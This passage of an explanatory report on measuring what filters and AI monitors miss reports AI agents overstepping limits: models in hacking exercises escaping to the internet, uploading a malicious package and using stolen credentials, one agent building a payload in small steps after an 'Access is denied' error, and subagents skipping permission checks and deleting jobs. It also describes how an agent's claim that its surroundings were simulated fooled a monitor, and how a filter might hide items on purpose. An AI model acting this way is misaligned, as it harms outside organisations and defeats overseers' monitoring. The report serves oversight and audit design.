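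The number of misses found depends on how hard people look. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes 18 interval cancers in patients who had earlier breast surgery or markers left from a biopsy. The AI tool had marked the right spot in only three of them. Eight of the 18 were found as lumps that someone could feel, one by chance on a chest scan, and nine on MRI scans given because the patients were at high risk. Without those MRI scans, half of the cancers would have stayed hidden for longer, and screening would have appeared to miss fewer.

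An AI company may have even less complete follow-up. If one of its agents breaks into another firm's system, that firm may never notice, or may not know whose agent was responsible. The company also has to keep rejected transcripts long enough to trace an incident back to them. In the breast surgery study, half of the cancers took more than 239 days to be discovered, so a company that deleted its transcripts after six months could lose the evidence for harms that take this long to appear.

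Results from follow-up can also arrive too late to be useful. MASAI began enrolling women in April 2021 and published its count of interval cancers in January 2026. In November 2026, England began a trial of AI-assisted screening due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). If it follows each woman for two years, as MASAI did, its count won't be complete until late 2031. After a wait that long, a company that replaces its monitor every few months would get results for one it no longer uses.

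Suppose a filter has found 100 relevant transcripts, and over the following year investigators trace 12 incidents to transcripts it rejected. If every miss had led to a noticed incident by then, recall would be 89%. If only half had, there would be 24 misses and recall would be 81%. If one in ten had, there would be 120 misses and recall would be 45%. Investigators can't tell from the incidents alone which of these is right.

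Some harms may never cause an incident that anyone notices. An agent could copy confidential data without disturbing anything, leave a security hole that nobody has used yet, or deliberately do poor work on a safety study whose conclusions people then accept. A year without incidents is weak evidence that the filter catches such cases, because the year would probably look the same if the filter missed them all.

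## What is known about misses by AI companies' own monitors?

Anthropic and OpenAI use models to read the transcripts of agents working inside their companies. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, they are the only developers known to have published information about this monitoring. The most detailed evidence on misses comes from Anthropic, which discovered in 2026 that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems months earlier without anyone noticing.

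The break-ins happened during capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside partner. These exercises test a model's hacking skills by having it break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden data. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and they attacked real systems. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

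### Why nobody noticed at first

Anthropic was already monitoring its internal coding agents, but it acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that there was a gap in its monitoring of evaluations. It watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for the rest it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of the transcripts. Transcripts outside the sample never reached the automated review, so its recall had no effect on whether problems in them were found.

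The victims didn't report the incidents either. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reached two of the three organisations it first identified, and that neither had detected the activity. PyPI's own security systems removed the malicious package in under an hour, but the PyPI team later heard about the incident from Anthropic. Waiting for complaints would not have revealed these misses, at least in the months before Anthropic looked for them.

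Anthropic started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sees this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would reveal seriously misaligned models. The US congressman Greg Casar similarly wrote in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents (Casar, 2026).

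OpenAI's case involved a different kind of miss, in which people saw the evidence but didn't recognise how much it mattered. According to Casar, OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident acknowledges that an internal team saw the models communicating without authorisation in late May, but that nobody escalated it.

### Three searches for the same kind of incident

In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Within a day, the company had found three incidents involving six runs. It used an AI agent to search for the transcripts so that it could work quickly.

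In August, Anthropic staff assembling transcripts to share with METR found a set that the July search had left out, even though the models in it also had internet access. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Reading all 141,006 runs in the July search by hand would not have uncovered this incident, because it wasn't among them. Staff found it because they had a second reason to list the company's transcripts. On 2 September, Casar was still asking whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones, and the company disclosed the fourth days later.

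Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training environments, logs of subagents (agents that other agents start), and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, narrowed these to 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. Anthropic reports that this review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

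Each step could lose incidents in its own way:

| Step | Transcripts | Incidents found | What the step could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine reviews before July | A sample of evaluations | None of the four | Incidents outside the sample |
| July search | 141,006 | 3 | Incidents in transcripts left out of the search |
| Wider search, first scan | 481 million | Not yet judged | Incidents with no visible sign of internet access |
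| Wider search, review by Claude | 9.2 million | 4 | Incidents that Claude read and judged harmless |

The July search found three of the four incidents now known, or 75%. With only four cases, the exact 95% confidence interval is 19% to 99%.

### How much does the wider search prove?

Even if the four known incidents had been a random sample of all such incidents, finding all four again would show only that recall was at least about 47%, at 95% confidence. A search that caught half of all incidents would find all four about 6% of the time.

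The four incidents were not a random sample. Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the wider search, and all four happened in exercises from the same partner. If a search method tends to catch either all such exercises or none of them, the four incidents are closer to a single test case, and one success out of one shows only that recall is at least 5%. Counting the seven runs instead of the four incidents would raise this lower bound to 65%, but four of those runs repeated the same exercise and attacked the same organisation.

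Capture–recapture doesn't help here because both searches looked for models that had reached the internet, and both would probably miss the same unusual cases. The July search found three incidents and the wider search found four, including those three, so the estimated total is 3 × 4 ÷ 3, or four, which would mean the wider search missed nothing.

The first scan dropped about 472 million transcripts. Checking 3,000 of them at random and finding no incidents would still allow about 470,000 misses. To rule out ten or more misses, people would have to check about 122 million transcripts, roughly a quarter of the pool, and find no incidents. At one minute per transcript, that would take about a thousand working years, and some of the transcripts record runs that lasted more than a day. By the theorem on minimum audit sizes, even the best possible audit design would need around 45 million checks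 if it always certified a scan that missed nothing.

A better argument for trusting the first scan is that a model attacking a website normally has to use its address, so the address should appear in the transcript. This gives a reason to expect few misses of this kind, even without sampling. The argument could fail if the logs leave out part of what the agent did, or if the agent's code assembles the address from pieces. It also doesn't apply to misbehaviour that needs no internet access, such as sabotaging a training experiment, which the search wasn't designed to find.

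The argument doesn't cover the second stage either, where Claude had to judge what 9.2 million transcripts showed. To rule out ten or more misses at that stage, someone would have to check about 2.4 million of the transcripts and find no misses. Testing Claude with planted cases would take less work. If Anthropic inserted 300 new incidents of this kind and Claude picked out all of them, its recall on such cases would be at least 99%.

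The search result is also limited to incidents of "similar or worse severity," so even a check of the rejected transcripts would not rule out milder ones. In a separate scan of recent internal evaluations, Anthropic found several misconfigurations that models had used, although none had led to a break-in outside the test environment.

The count of four leaves out another known incident, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in its own testing. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog summary of the company's report, AISI ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of the runs the models acted against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts at the time of its report. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so its rate of ten in 122 isn't comparable with Anthropic's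 six in 141,006. Still, outside testers may hold transcripts that a company's own search doesn't cover.

### Would the monitor have caught the incidents?

Anthropic also replayed the first three incidents through its offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterward. The test used Claude Opus 4.8 to flag suspicious actions and a second-stage filter to remove false alarms. The monitor mainly looks for catastrophic sabotage but is also meant to catch unusually reckless actions.

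The monitor would probably have missed the most serious incident, in which it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The agent had written in its reasoning that the environment was a simulation, and the monitor classified the actions as permitted on that basis. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the instructions, commands and results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50% of the actions.

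In the Opus 4.7 incident, the monitor flagged about half of the actions during the attack, even with the reasoning included. It would also have flagged the third incident, which involved an unreleased research model, but only because the agent noticed the harm it had caused and wrote about it. The monitor didn't flag the agent's commands or their results, perhaps because the transcript contained little other sign of harm.

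The monitor caught two of three incidents, so the 95% confidence interval for its recall is 9% to 99%. The replay is better evidence of why a monitor misses things than of how often it does. It is one of the few published tests on real misbehaviour rather than constructed examples.

Anthropic also tried two safeguards from its public products. Auto mode, a classifier in the company's coding tool, blocks dangerous actions. The cyber classifiers block hacking by users.

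| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor, with the agent's reasoning | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% | Incident flagged, but only because the agent described the harm |
| Auto mode | 66% of actions blocked | 55% | 7% |
| Cyber classifiers, actions only | More than 40% of turns flagged | More than 40% | More than 40% |

The chance of catching an incident can differ from the share of actions flagged. One flag from a cyber classifier is enough to end a session, so a classifier that flags 40% of turns would almost certainly stop a long attack. Auto mode, by contrast, lets the agent continue after a block, and Mythos 5 often tried a similar action again.

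Anthropic doesn't use either safeguard in hacking exercises because both flag so much of what the exercises require. The classifiers even reacted to the instructions at the start, before the models had done anything. High recall on these three transcripts therefore doesn't show that the classifiers can tell an attack on a real company from an attack on a fictional one. Auto mode scored low on the research model because it had been instructed to leave intended capture-the-flag activity alone, and this run looked like an ordinary exercise.

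Since the incidents, Anthropic has built a classifier that stops a model when it probes the boundaries of its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Anthropic reports that the classifier reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents. But the company built it in response to them, so this result doesn't measure its recall on new cases.

### How much does routine monitoring cover?

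A monitor can only flag what it reads. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August risk report lists sampling rates that vary widely between kinds of internal traffic. In the table below, a tool call is a command that an agent sends to another program.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with extended reasoning from common agent software | Response only | All |
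| Responses with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Response only | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and response | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and response | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and response | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second stage removes false alarms and passes about 50 transcripts a week to researchers. According to the blog, the 0.2% group includes the incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low".

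A low sampling rate matters less the longer the misbehaviour lasts. In the group sampled at 0.2%, if all the harm happens in a single exchange, the monitor has a 0.2% chance of reading it. If a harmful run consists of 1,000 exchanges, each sampled independently, the monitor has an 86% chance of reading at least one. If it flags half of the harmful exchanges it reads, the chance of at least one flag is 63%. If it flags 1%, as with Mythos 5, the chance is 2%.

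These rates describe the system before the summer's changes. By September, Anthropic reported that offline monitoring covered nearly all internal use of agents. The company was also running an extra classifier on its internal traffic to look for incidents like these.

Better sampling doesn't help when the company keeps no record. The risk report describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic neither logged nor monitored this employee's AI use. Old instructions caused the agent to start subagents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff discovered the unmonitored agents only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

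A much larger gap affected a filter for human users. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted eleven months. The contractors were giving feedback on the company's models. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of what they would have flagged, so nothing suspicious reached a reviewer.

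Anthropic later ran another model over the transcripts it had kept. The model flagged 62, not counting deliberate tests, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. Reading only the flagged transcripts can't put a useful limit on what the model missed in the rest.

The company also argues that serious help with a bioweapon would take repeated conversations over weeks. This is reasonable, because each conversation gives the filter another chance to catch the misuse. If its errors were independent, a filter that recognised only 5% of harmful exchanges would still flag at least one 99.4% of the time when a user needed 100 of them. But errors often cluster, as when the monitor missed nearly all of Mythos 5's many harmful actions for the same reason.

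### OpenAI's monitor of internal coding agents

OpenAI has reported much broader coverage. In March 2026, its monitor read all but 0.1% of the traffic from internal coding agents, according to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. Most of the unmonitored traffic came from custom or local set-ups. At that rate, if the company ran 30 million coding sessions in five months, up to 30,000 would have gone unmonitored. Custom set-ups may also carry different risks from standard ones.

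The monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking to read the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool results. It reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end and assigned a category and severity level. In five months, no real conversation triggered the highest level, which is for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 triggered a moderate alert.

Many of those 1,000 conversations came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system, so there were fewer real problems than the number of alerts suggests. The tests could also serve as planted cases, but recall can't be calculated from the 1,000 alerts without knowing how many tests were staged.

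Some alerts concerned agents that worked around restrictions to finish a task. One agent got an "Access is denied" error, then tried to obscure suspicious content and built a payload in small steps so that no single step looked harmful. It eventually switched to an approach that followed the rules. OpenAI found that the wording of its own instructions had encouraged this behaviour. Changing the wording made such cases less common but didn't eliminate them.

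OpenAI's main evidence about misses is that its monitor flagged every conversation that employees had separately reported, along with others that people might not have noticed. A capture–recapture estimate based on this would put the monitor's catch rate at 100%, even if employees had reported only one conversation. The estimate would also cover only the kinds of problem that employees notice and report.

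The monitor also caught every case in a separate test in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes. OpenAI noted that this test is easier in several respects than monitoring real work. It also said that it could not yet confidently measure misses (false negatives) on open-ended real traffic, and would need more targeted tests to do so. The monitor raised no top-level alerts in tens of millions of sessions, but it is unclear from the published figures whether severe misbehaviour was absent or the monitor missed it.

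### What would outsiders need to know?

GovAI concludes that outsiders can't assess how well Anthropic's or OpenAI's offline monitoring works. Both companies use synthetic attacks, a form of planted case in which a transcript is constructed to contain the harmful actions a misaligned model might take. Anthropic has reported how often its monitors flag such transcripts, but a later filter may discard a flagged transcript before anyone sees it. Outsiders can learn little from OpenAI's result on employee reports if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour.

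GovAI recommends that companies publish four figures:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Share of model outputs monitored, for each type of deployment | Losses before the monitor |
| Share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to people | Losses at every automated stage |
| Share of those attacks that reviewers escalate | Losses when people dismiss what they see |
| Time between an attack and its detection | How long an attack can continue before anyone responds |

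Fifth, it recommends that synthetic attacks resemble those a real misaligned model might carry out, because otherwise the second and third figures mean little.

One figure isn't enough because losses compound across stages, as in the earlier example of a keyword search, a ranking model and human reviewers. A company could publish a high catch rate for its monitor alone even if the whole process missed more than half of the attacks.

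Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) three days after publishing it in April, clarifying that it had tested one key component of its monitoring system against deliberate attacks, not the full system. The September replay was more complete because it included the second-stage filter, but it still left out the human reviewers.

There is some evidence that human review loses items too. When Anthropic's automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, and models continued to train in those environments. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. It has not quantified the mistakes, and judging a training environment is a different task from judging an agent's transcript. But a company that measured only its automated stages would not count losses like these.

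The fourth figure depends on when timing starts. OpenAI counts its 30 minutes from the end of a session. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and the malicious package was online for less than one hour. A review after the session could have cut the delay in discovering the incidents from months to minutes, but it would have come too late to keep the package off those 15 systems.

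The fifth recommendation may be the hardest to follow, because a company has to think of a case before it can plant it. Anthropic says it had never, before the incidents, tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its intended scope.

The company later built simulations of the incidents, in which Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. In all of those runs, the model's reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake, this time correctly. A monitor tested on these transcripts would be judging actions that caused no real harm, which is a different problem from recognising real harm that an agent describes as simulated.

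Outside evaluators have begun to examine the monitoring. A METR employee spent three weeks in February and March attacking Anthropic's pipeline and found several new weaknesses, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic has fixed some of them. In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was fairly brief and based only on the risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers say they didn't change their conclusions.

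METR's agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents has wider terms. It runs for an initial eight weeks, which the two organisations can extend. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. Investigators could use this access to compile their own list of what Anthropic's models ran and compare it with what the company searched. A comparison of this kind revealed the fourth incident.

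## Does a measured miss rate still hold if the filter changes or hides items on purpose?

Anthropic changed its monitoring after the 2026 break-ins, so the catch rates it measured on the old system may not apply to the new one. Any audit covers one filter and one set of items. If an auditor samples the transcripts a monitor rejected in January, the resulting bound on missed items holds for February only if the filter and the incoming transcripts stay much the same.

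A new model version can miss different items, so it needs its own audit. Recall can also fall even if the filter stays the same. In the earlier example of a filter that rarely catches faked test results, recall drops from 87.5% to 57.5% when faked results grow from a tenth of all misbehaviour to half. Google's *Rules of Machine Learning* advises developers who train a model on data up to 5 January to test it on data from 6 January onwards, because it will probably do somewhat worse on new data.

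Developers who use audit labels to improve a filter need fresh labels to certify the new version. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari apply this even to developers who are told only that the filter failed its audit, because knowing it failed gives them information about where the misses are.

Developers can prepare for a filter change by sealing part of the sample. Suppose people label 600 random rejected items, and the developers see the labels for only 300 of them. The other 300 stay sealed. The developers then build a new version, which passes on 100 of the sealed items. The remaining 200 are a random sample of the items that both versions reject. If none of the 200 is relevant, at most about 1.5% of all the items that both versions reject are relevant. Items that only the new version rejects need a separate sample.

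### Checking continuously

A monitor that runs all year needs repeated audits, and each audit can raise a false alarm. If an auditor tests the monitor every week and each test has a 5% false alarm rate, a monitor that never changes has a 93% chance of setting off at least one alarm within a year.

A confidence sequence avoids this. It is a series of bounds, one computed after each new label, with at most a 5% chance that any of them is ever wrong, so the auditor can check the latest bound after every label and stop at any time.

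An auditor can build such a sequence by treating the audit as a series of bets. Suppose the auditor wants to show that less than 1% of the rejected pool is relevant. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on each randomly drawn item, at odds that would be fair if exactly 1% of the pool were relevant. For example, each irrelevant item might multiply the stake by about 1.008, and each relevant item divide it by five. If 1% or more of the pool is relevant, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. A stake of 20, whenever the auditor reaches it, is therefore evidence at the usual 5% error rate that less than 1% of the pool is relevant.

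With this bet, the auditor needs 373 clean checks, compared with 299 for a fixed-size sample. But the auditor can continue after finding a relevant item, which a fixed-size sample doesn't allow. Each relevant item found adds about 200 to the number of clean checks needed.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use confidence sequences to monitor models after release. Their test raises an alarm only when a model's error rate has risen by more than a tolerated amount, so harmless changes in the data don't trigger it. The limit on false alarms holds even if the data keep drifting. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) describes a related method that marks a model's thresholds as unreliable once the resulting risk appears to exceed the permitted level.

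When the data drift, the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas tracks the average error since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a recent decline. Suppose 0.1% of rejected items were relevant over the first 10,000 checks, and the share then jumps to 1%. The average reaches 0.2% only after about 1,250 more checks. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every point in time and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. Users then judge the procedure by how long it usually runs before a false alarm and how quickly it detects a real change.

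All these methods need correct labels, though the labels may arrive late or cover only some items. To get them for a monitor, people have to keep checking a random sample of the transcripts it rejects. In the made-up stream, about 0.01% of rejected transcripts are relevant, so even a tenfold rise in that share would add only about one relevant transcript per 1,000 checked.

### How a blind spot survives retraining

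Developers often retrain a filter on people's judgements of the items it showed them. If the filter never shows people a certain kind of relevant item, they never label one, and the next version learns nothing about that kind.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. In their bail example, a court finds out whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant, so the defendants with known outcomes are not a random sample of all defendants.

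D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls the same problem from work for a small-loans company. Repayment records showed who was right when staff had granted a loan that a model would have refused, but there were no records to check when staff had refused a loan that the model would have granted.

Someone who compares a new filter with an old one also lacks some of the labels they need. Suppose each filter would pass on 10,000 transcripts, and 6,000 of them are the same. People have already labelled those 6,000, but anywhere from none to all of the new filter's other 4,000 could be relevant. Overseers are better off than lenders here, because a refused loan never produces a repayment record, but people can still read a rejected transcript if the company has kept it.

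Retraining on selective labels can move a model far from the right answer. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which every applicant would repay a loan. The applicants fall into two groups, and the first model accepts only the smaller one, which contains a tenth of them. Everyone in that group repays, so retraining makes the model favor it as strongly as the model's settings allow, whereas a model trained on all applicants would accept everyone.

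More data of the same kind doesn't help. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) proves that when a fixed cut-off wrongly rejects an entire group, a model can fit the resulting labels as well as any other and still reject the whole group. Giving rare labels more weight doesn't help either. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this reweighting requires every item to have some chance of receiving a label, and items that people always reject have none.

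Kilbertus and colleagues recommend adding some randomness to the decisions. Google similarly advises letting a random 1% of all messages through a spam filter and learning from those. A filter that blocked 75% of spam would still block at least 74%, and the labels would cover all kinds of messages, including those the filter would have blocked. Google warns that this becomes less practical for filters that block 95% or more, although an even smaller random share is enough to measure performance.

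A monitor that rejects 99% of transcripts is well past that point. In the made-up stream, reading a random 1% of the rejected pool would add 9,900 transcripts, nearly doubling what people read. A random share this small exposes common blind spots sooner than rare ones. On average, it would contain one of the 100 missed transcripts. If the filter had missed 2,000 transcripts of faked test results, it would contain about 20 of them, enough to alert people to the problem.

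### Auditing a filter that may be hiding items

A filter might also hide items on purpose, because an attacker has tampered with it or because training gave it aims that conflict with the overseers'. A random sample of the rejected items can still measure what the filter missed.

Once the filter has sorted the items, the rejected pool is a fixed set of N₀ items, M of them relevant. The overseers then draw n items, with every possible set of n equally likely. The chance that they draw none of the M relevant items depends only on N₀, M and n. The earlier bounds therefore hold whether the filter rejected the relevant items by mistake or on purpose.

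The argument holds only if the filter has no influence over the audit. Election researchers have studied this requirement closely, because vote-counting machines could be running malicious software. Officials can audit these machines by checking randomly chosen paper ballots by hand. Experience with these audits suggests five conditions for auditing an untrusted filter.

**The overseers hold a complete list of items.** They can't draw an item that isn't on the list, so the bound doesn't cover it. Election auditors use a ballot manifest, a record of how many ballots exist and where officials store them. According to *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026), officials usually count each batch by hand so that the manifest doesn't depend on the voting software. The paper proposes testing the manifest by sampling, which takes less work.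 Overseers of AI agents could draw 300 random entries from billing records and look for the matching transcripts on their list. If they found all 300, at most about 1% of billed runs would be missing from the list.

The filter must commit to its decisions before the sample is drawn. If it could change them afterwards, the sampled items might no longer represent the rest. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) similarly requires a voting system to commit to its reading of each ballot before an audit that compares individual ballots with the machine's records. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, show that samples may have to be larger if an adversary can watch the sample grow and choose later items in response. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) applies their analysis to reservoir sampling, which keeps a fixed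 number of random items from a continuing stream.

**The filter can't predict or influence the draw.** *Assessing the accuracy of the Australian Senate count* (2022) explains that malicious software could otherwise confine its errors to ballots that nobody will check. It recommends that officials publish the selection procedure in advance, then start it with a random number generated in public, for example by rolling dice. Observers can rerun the procedure to confirm that officials drew the right ballots. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) suggests rolling 20 ten-sided dice, which allows 10²⁰ starting numbers.

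**A measured miss rate is valid only if nobody has altered the records.** If a transcript leaves out a harmful action, even a careful checker will judge the transcript harmless. Election officials run separate compliance audits, in which they examine custody logs and the physical security of the ballots. *SOBA* (2011) explains that these audits are necessary even when a voting system is designed so that counting errors leave traces in the paper records, because the design doesn't guarantee that the records stay intact.

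The bound is useful only if the people checking the sample don't rely on the filter's model. If they read only summaries written by that model, they may recognise none of the relevant items in the sample, and the bound would be useless. Original transcripts are safer, but an agent's own account can also mislead, as it misled Anthropic's monitor.

Under these conditions, the bound holds even if the filter hides items on purpose, but it is no tighter than it would be otherwise. A filter that hid only a handful of transcripts would probably still pass.

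### Methods that depend on an honest filter

Planted cases give a valid miss rate only if the filter treats them like real ones. Election officials in the United States have tested voting machines before elections for more than a century, using ballots with known votes. But *Logic and Accuracy Testing* (2022) notes that malware could detect the test and cheat only during the election. The tests are still worth running because they can catch faulty settings and less capable attackers. *Improving the Security of United States Elections with Robust Optimization* (2023) adds that they can reveal an attack before it affects any votes.

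Overseers know a filter has a problem if it misses planted cases, but they learn little if it catches them all, because it may recognise a test. A random audit avoids this weakness because people check decisions the filter has already made about real items.

Methods based on a filter's own scores also lose their guarantees. Curves fitted to the rate of finds, sums of predicted probabilities and the shortcut version of Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test all assume that low-ranked items are less likely to be relevant, but a filter that hides relevant items on purpose may give them its lowest scores. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate is still right on average, because the overseers set each item's chance of selection themselves, but using the filter's scores to set those chances may no longer save any reading.

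Agreement between similar models is even weaker evidence, because they tend to miss the same items. If overseers ran a second copy of the filter on the made-up stream, capture–recapture would estimate recall at 100% when it is actually 50%. Two models with different names could produce a similar result if they share training data or aims.

### The value of unpredictable checks

Random checks may also discourage violations. Game theorists study this with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources tries to catch someone who gains by breaking a rule. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) lists applications to arms control, tax auditing and fare evasion.

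In the simplest version, the other side would comply if the inspector always inspected, so the inspections would be wasted, but it would always violate if the inspector never inspected. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that in the only equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, both sides choose at random.

Suppose an inspector can make one inspection in two days. The violator gains 1 from an undetected violation, loses 1 from a detected one, and can see whether the inspector came on the first day. If the inspector always comes on the same day, the violator acts on the other day and gains 1. The inspector's best plan is to come on the first day with probability one third, and otherwise on the second. A violation on the first day then goes undetected two thirds of the time, for an average gain of one third. Waiting gives the same average, because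 there is a one-third chance that the inspector came on the first day and the violator can safely gain 1 on the second. Otherwise the violator does nothing and gains 0.

The table applies von Stengel's formula to ten days with the same gain and penalty and at most one violation.

| Inspections in ten days | Violator's gain if the schedule is known | Average gain against the best random schedule |
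|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.001 |

Even nine inspections are useless if the violator knows which day will go uninspected. The inspector's best random schedule depends only on how many days and inspections remain, so the inspector can follow it without knowing about earlier undetected violations. This suits overseers, who don't know what the filter has already hidden.

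The inspector can also announce the probabilities, as long as the actual draw stays secret. In a version where a detected violation is bad for both sides, von Stengel shows that if the inspector commits to the random schedule, the other side complies while any inspections remain. Once the inspections run out, it has no reason to comply, so overseers should keep some chance of checking every item.

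A small chance of detection deters more when the penalty is larger. If overseers check 300 of 990,000 rejected transcripts, each has about a one in 3,300 chance of being selected. For the risk to outweigh the gain from hiding a single transcript, the penalty would have to be about 3,300 times the gain, even if the checkers never overlooked anything. The theory also assumes that the filter weighs gains against penalties, and a filter may not respond to the prospect of retraining or replacement in that way. The sampling bound holds whether or not the checks deter the filter from hiding items.

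## How much harm can the missed items do?

Even with a reliable limit on the number of missed items, overseers don't know how much damage those items can do. Kusa, Zuccon and colleagues (2023), in *Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation*, illustrate the problem with an invented review of five studies. Taken together, the studies show that an event is 2.65 times as common in the treated group as in the control group. A search that found only one of the studies would have a recall of 20%, whichever one it found. If it found the study with the most weight, the ratio would be 2.63, almost the same as for all five. If it found the study with the least weight, the ratio would be 0.52, which would reverse the conclusion.

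### Do missing studies change a review's conclusion?

Many systematic reviews end in a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies into one estimate. Researchers can measure the effect of missed studies by leaving studies out and recalculating the estimate. Kusa and colleagues did this for 32 Cochrane reviews with 824 combined results, removing publications at random.

| Publications removed from each review | Average recall | Results that changed | Results that nobody could calculate any more |
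|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 63% | 24% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 45% | 40% | 18% |

The third column counts any change beyond rounding, so it includes many that wouldn't matter to a doctor. Going by the published counts, only about eight of the 824 results changed direction when five publications were removed from each review. Ten times as many disappeared because the review had lost every study behind them. About half of the results had originally relied on only one or two studies.

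Norman, Leeflang and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy*, simulated reviewers who stop reading a ranked list early. The reviewers stopped once new studies barely changed the estimate, once they had found 15 relevant studies, or once they had read 1,000 records without finding another. On average, they found 70% of the relevant studies, and their estimates of a test's accuracy were off by 1.3 percentage points, less than the discrepancy of about 2 points introduced by recalculating published results. They read at most 2,308 records per review, compared with up to 43,363 if they had read everything.

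Some errors were larger than the average. Even with a cautious stopping rule, a single estimate could be off by as much as 8 points. The number of studies found mattered more than the share found. The last study added moved the estimate by up to 16 points in meta-analyses with at least five studies, but by at most 2 points in those with at least 20. A review that finds 20 of 40 studies may give a more stable estimate than one that finds all five that exist.

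Recalculating a single meta-analysis without the missed studies can also fail to reveal the most serious effect of leaving them out. *Decoding semi-automated title-abstract screening* (Gates, Gates and colleagues, 2020) tested an older screening tool, Abstrackr, in a simulation where people still checked its rejections. In a review of antipsychotic drugs, this process missed three of 127 studies, for a recall of 98%. One of the three contributed to eight meta-analyses. Removing it didn't change the statistical significance of seven, but in the eighth, an apparent reduction in compulsions among children with autism was no longer statistically significant.

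Another of the three missed studies wasn't in any meta-analysis, so removing it changed none of the recalculated figures. But it was the review's only evidence that newer antipsychotics raise the risk of type 2 diabetes, so a review with 98% recall would have left out a serious side effect.

Studies that an AI tool wrongly excludes from a review may often matter to its results. In a 2025 conference abstract, *Artificial Intelligence in Systematic Reviews*, Bishop, Sanderson and colleagues examined 17 primary publications that an AI tool had wrongly excluded from three reviews. They judged that 12 could have affected the results. These 12 covered a patient group or an outcome that no other study did, or they contradicted the other studies.

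### Stopping when the answer is clear

If a review is meant to inform a decision, reviewers could stop once they have enough evidence to decide, instead of aiming for a recall target. Fletcher and Stevenson test two such rules in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*. The rules suit questions with a threshold, such as whether a medical test detects more than 75% of cases. Reviewers work down a ranked list and update their estimate after each relevant study.

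The first rule, harmonic shrinkage, puts a margin around the threshold and narrows it as studies accumulate. If the threshold is θ (theta) and reviewers have found i relevant studies, they stop when every estimate so far is at least

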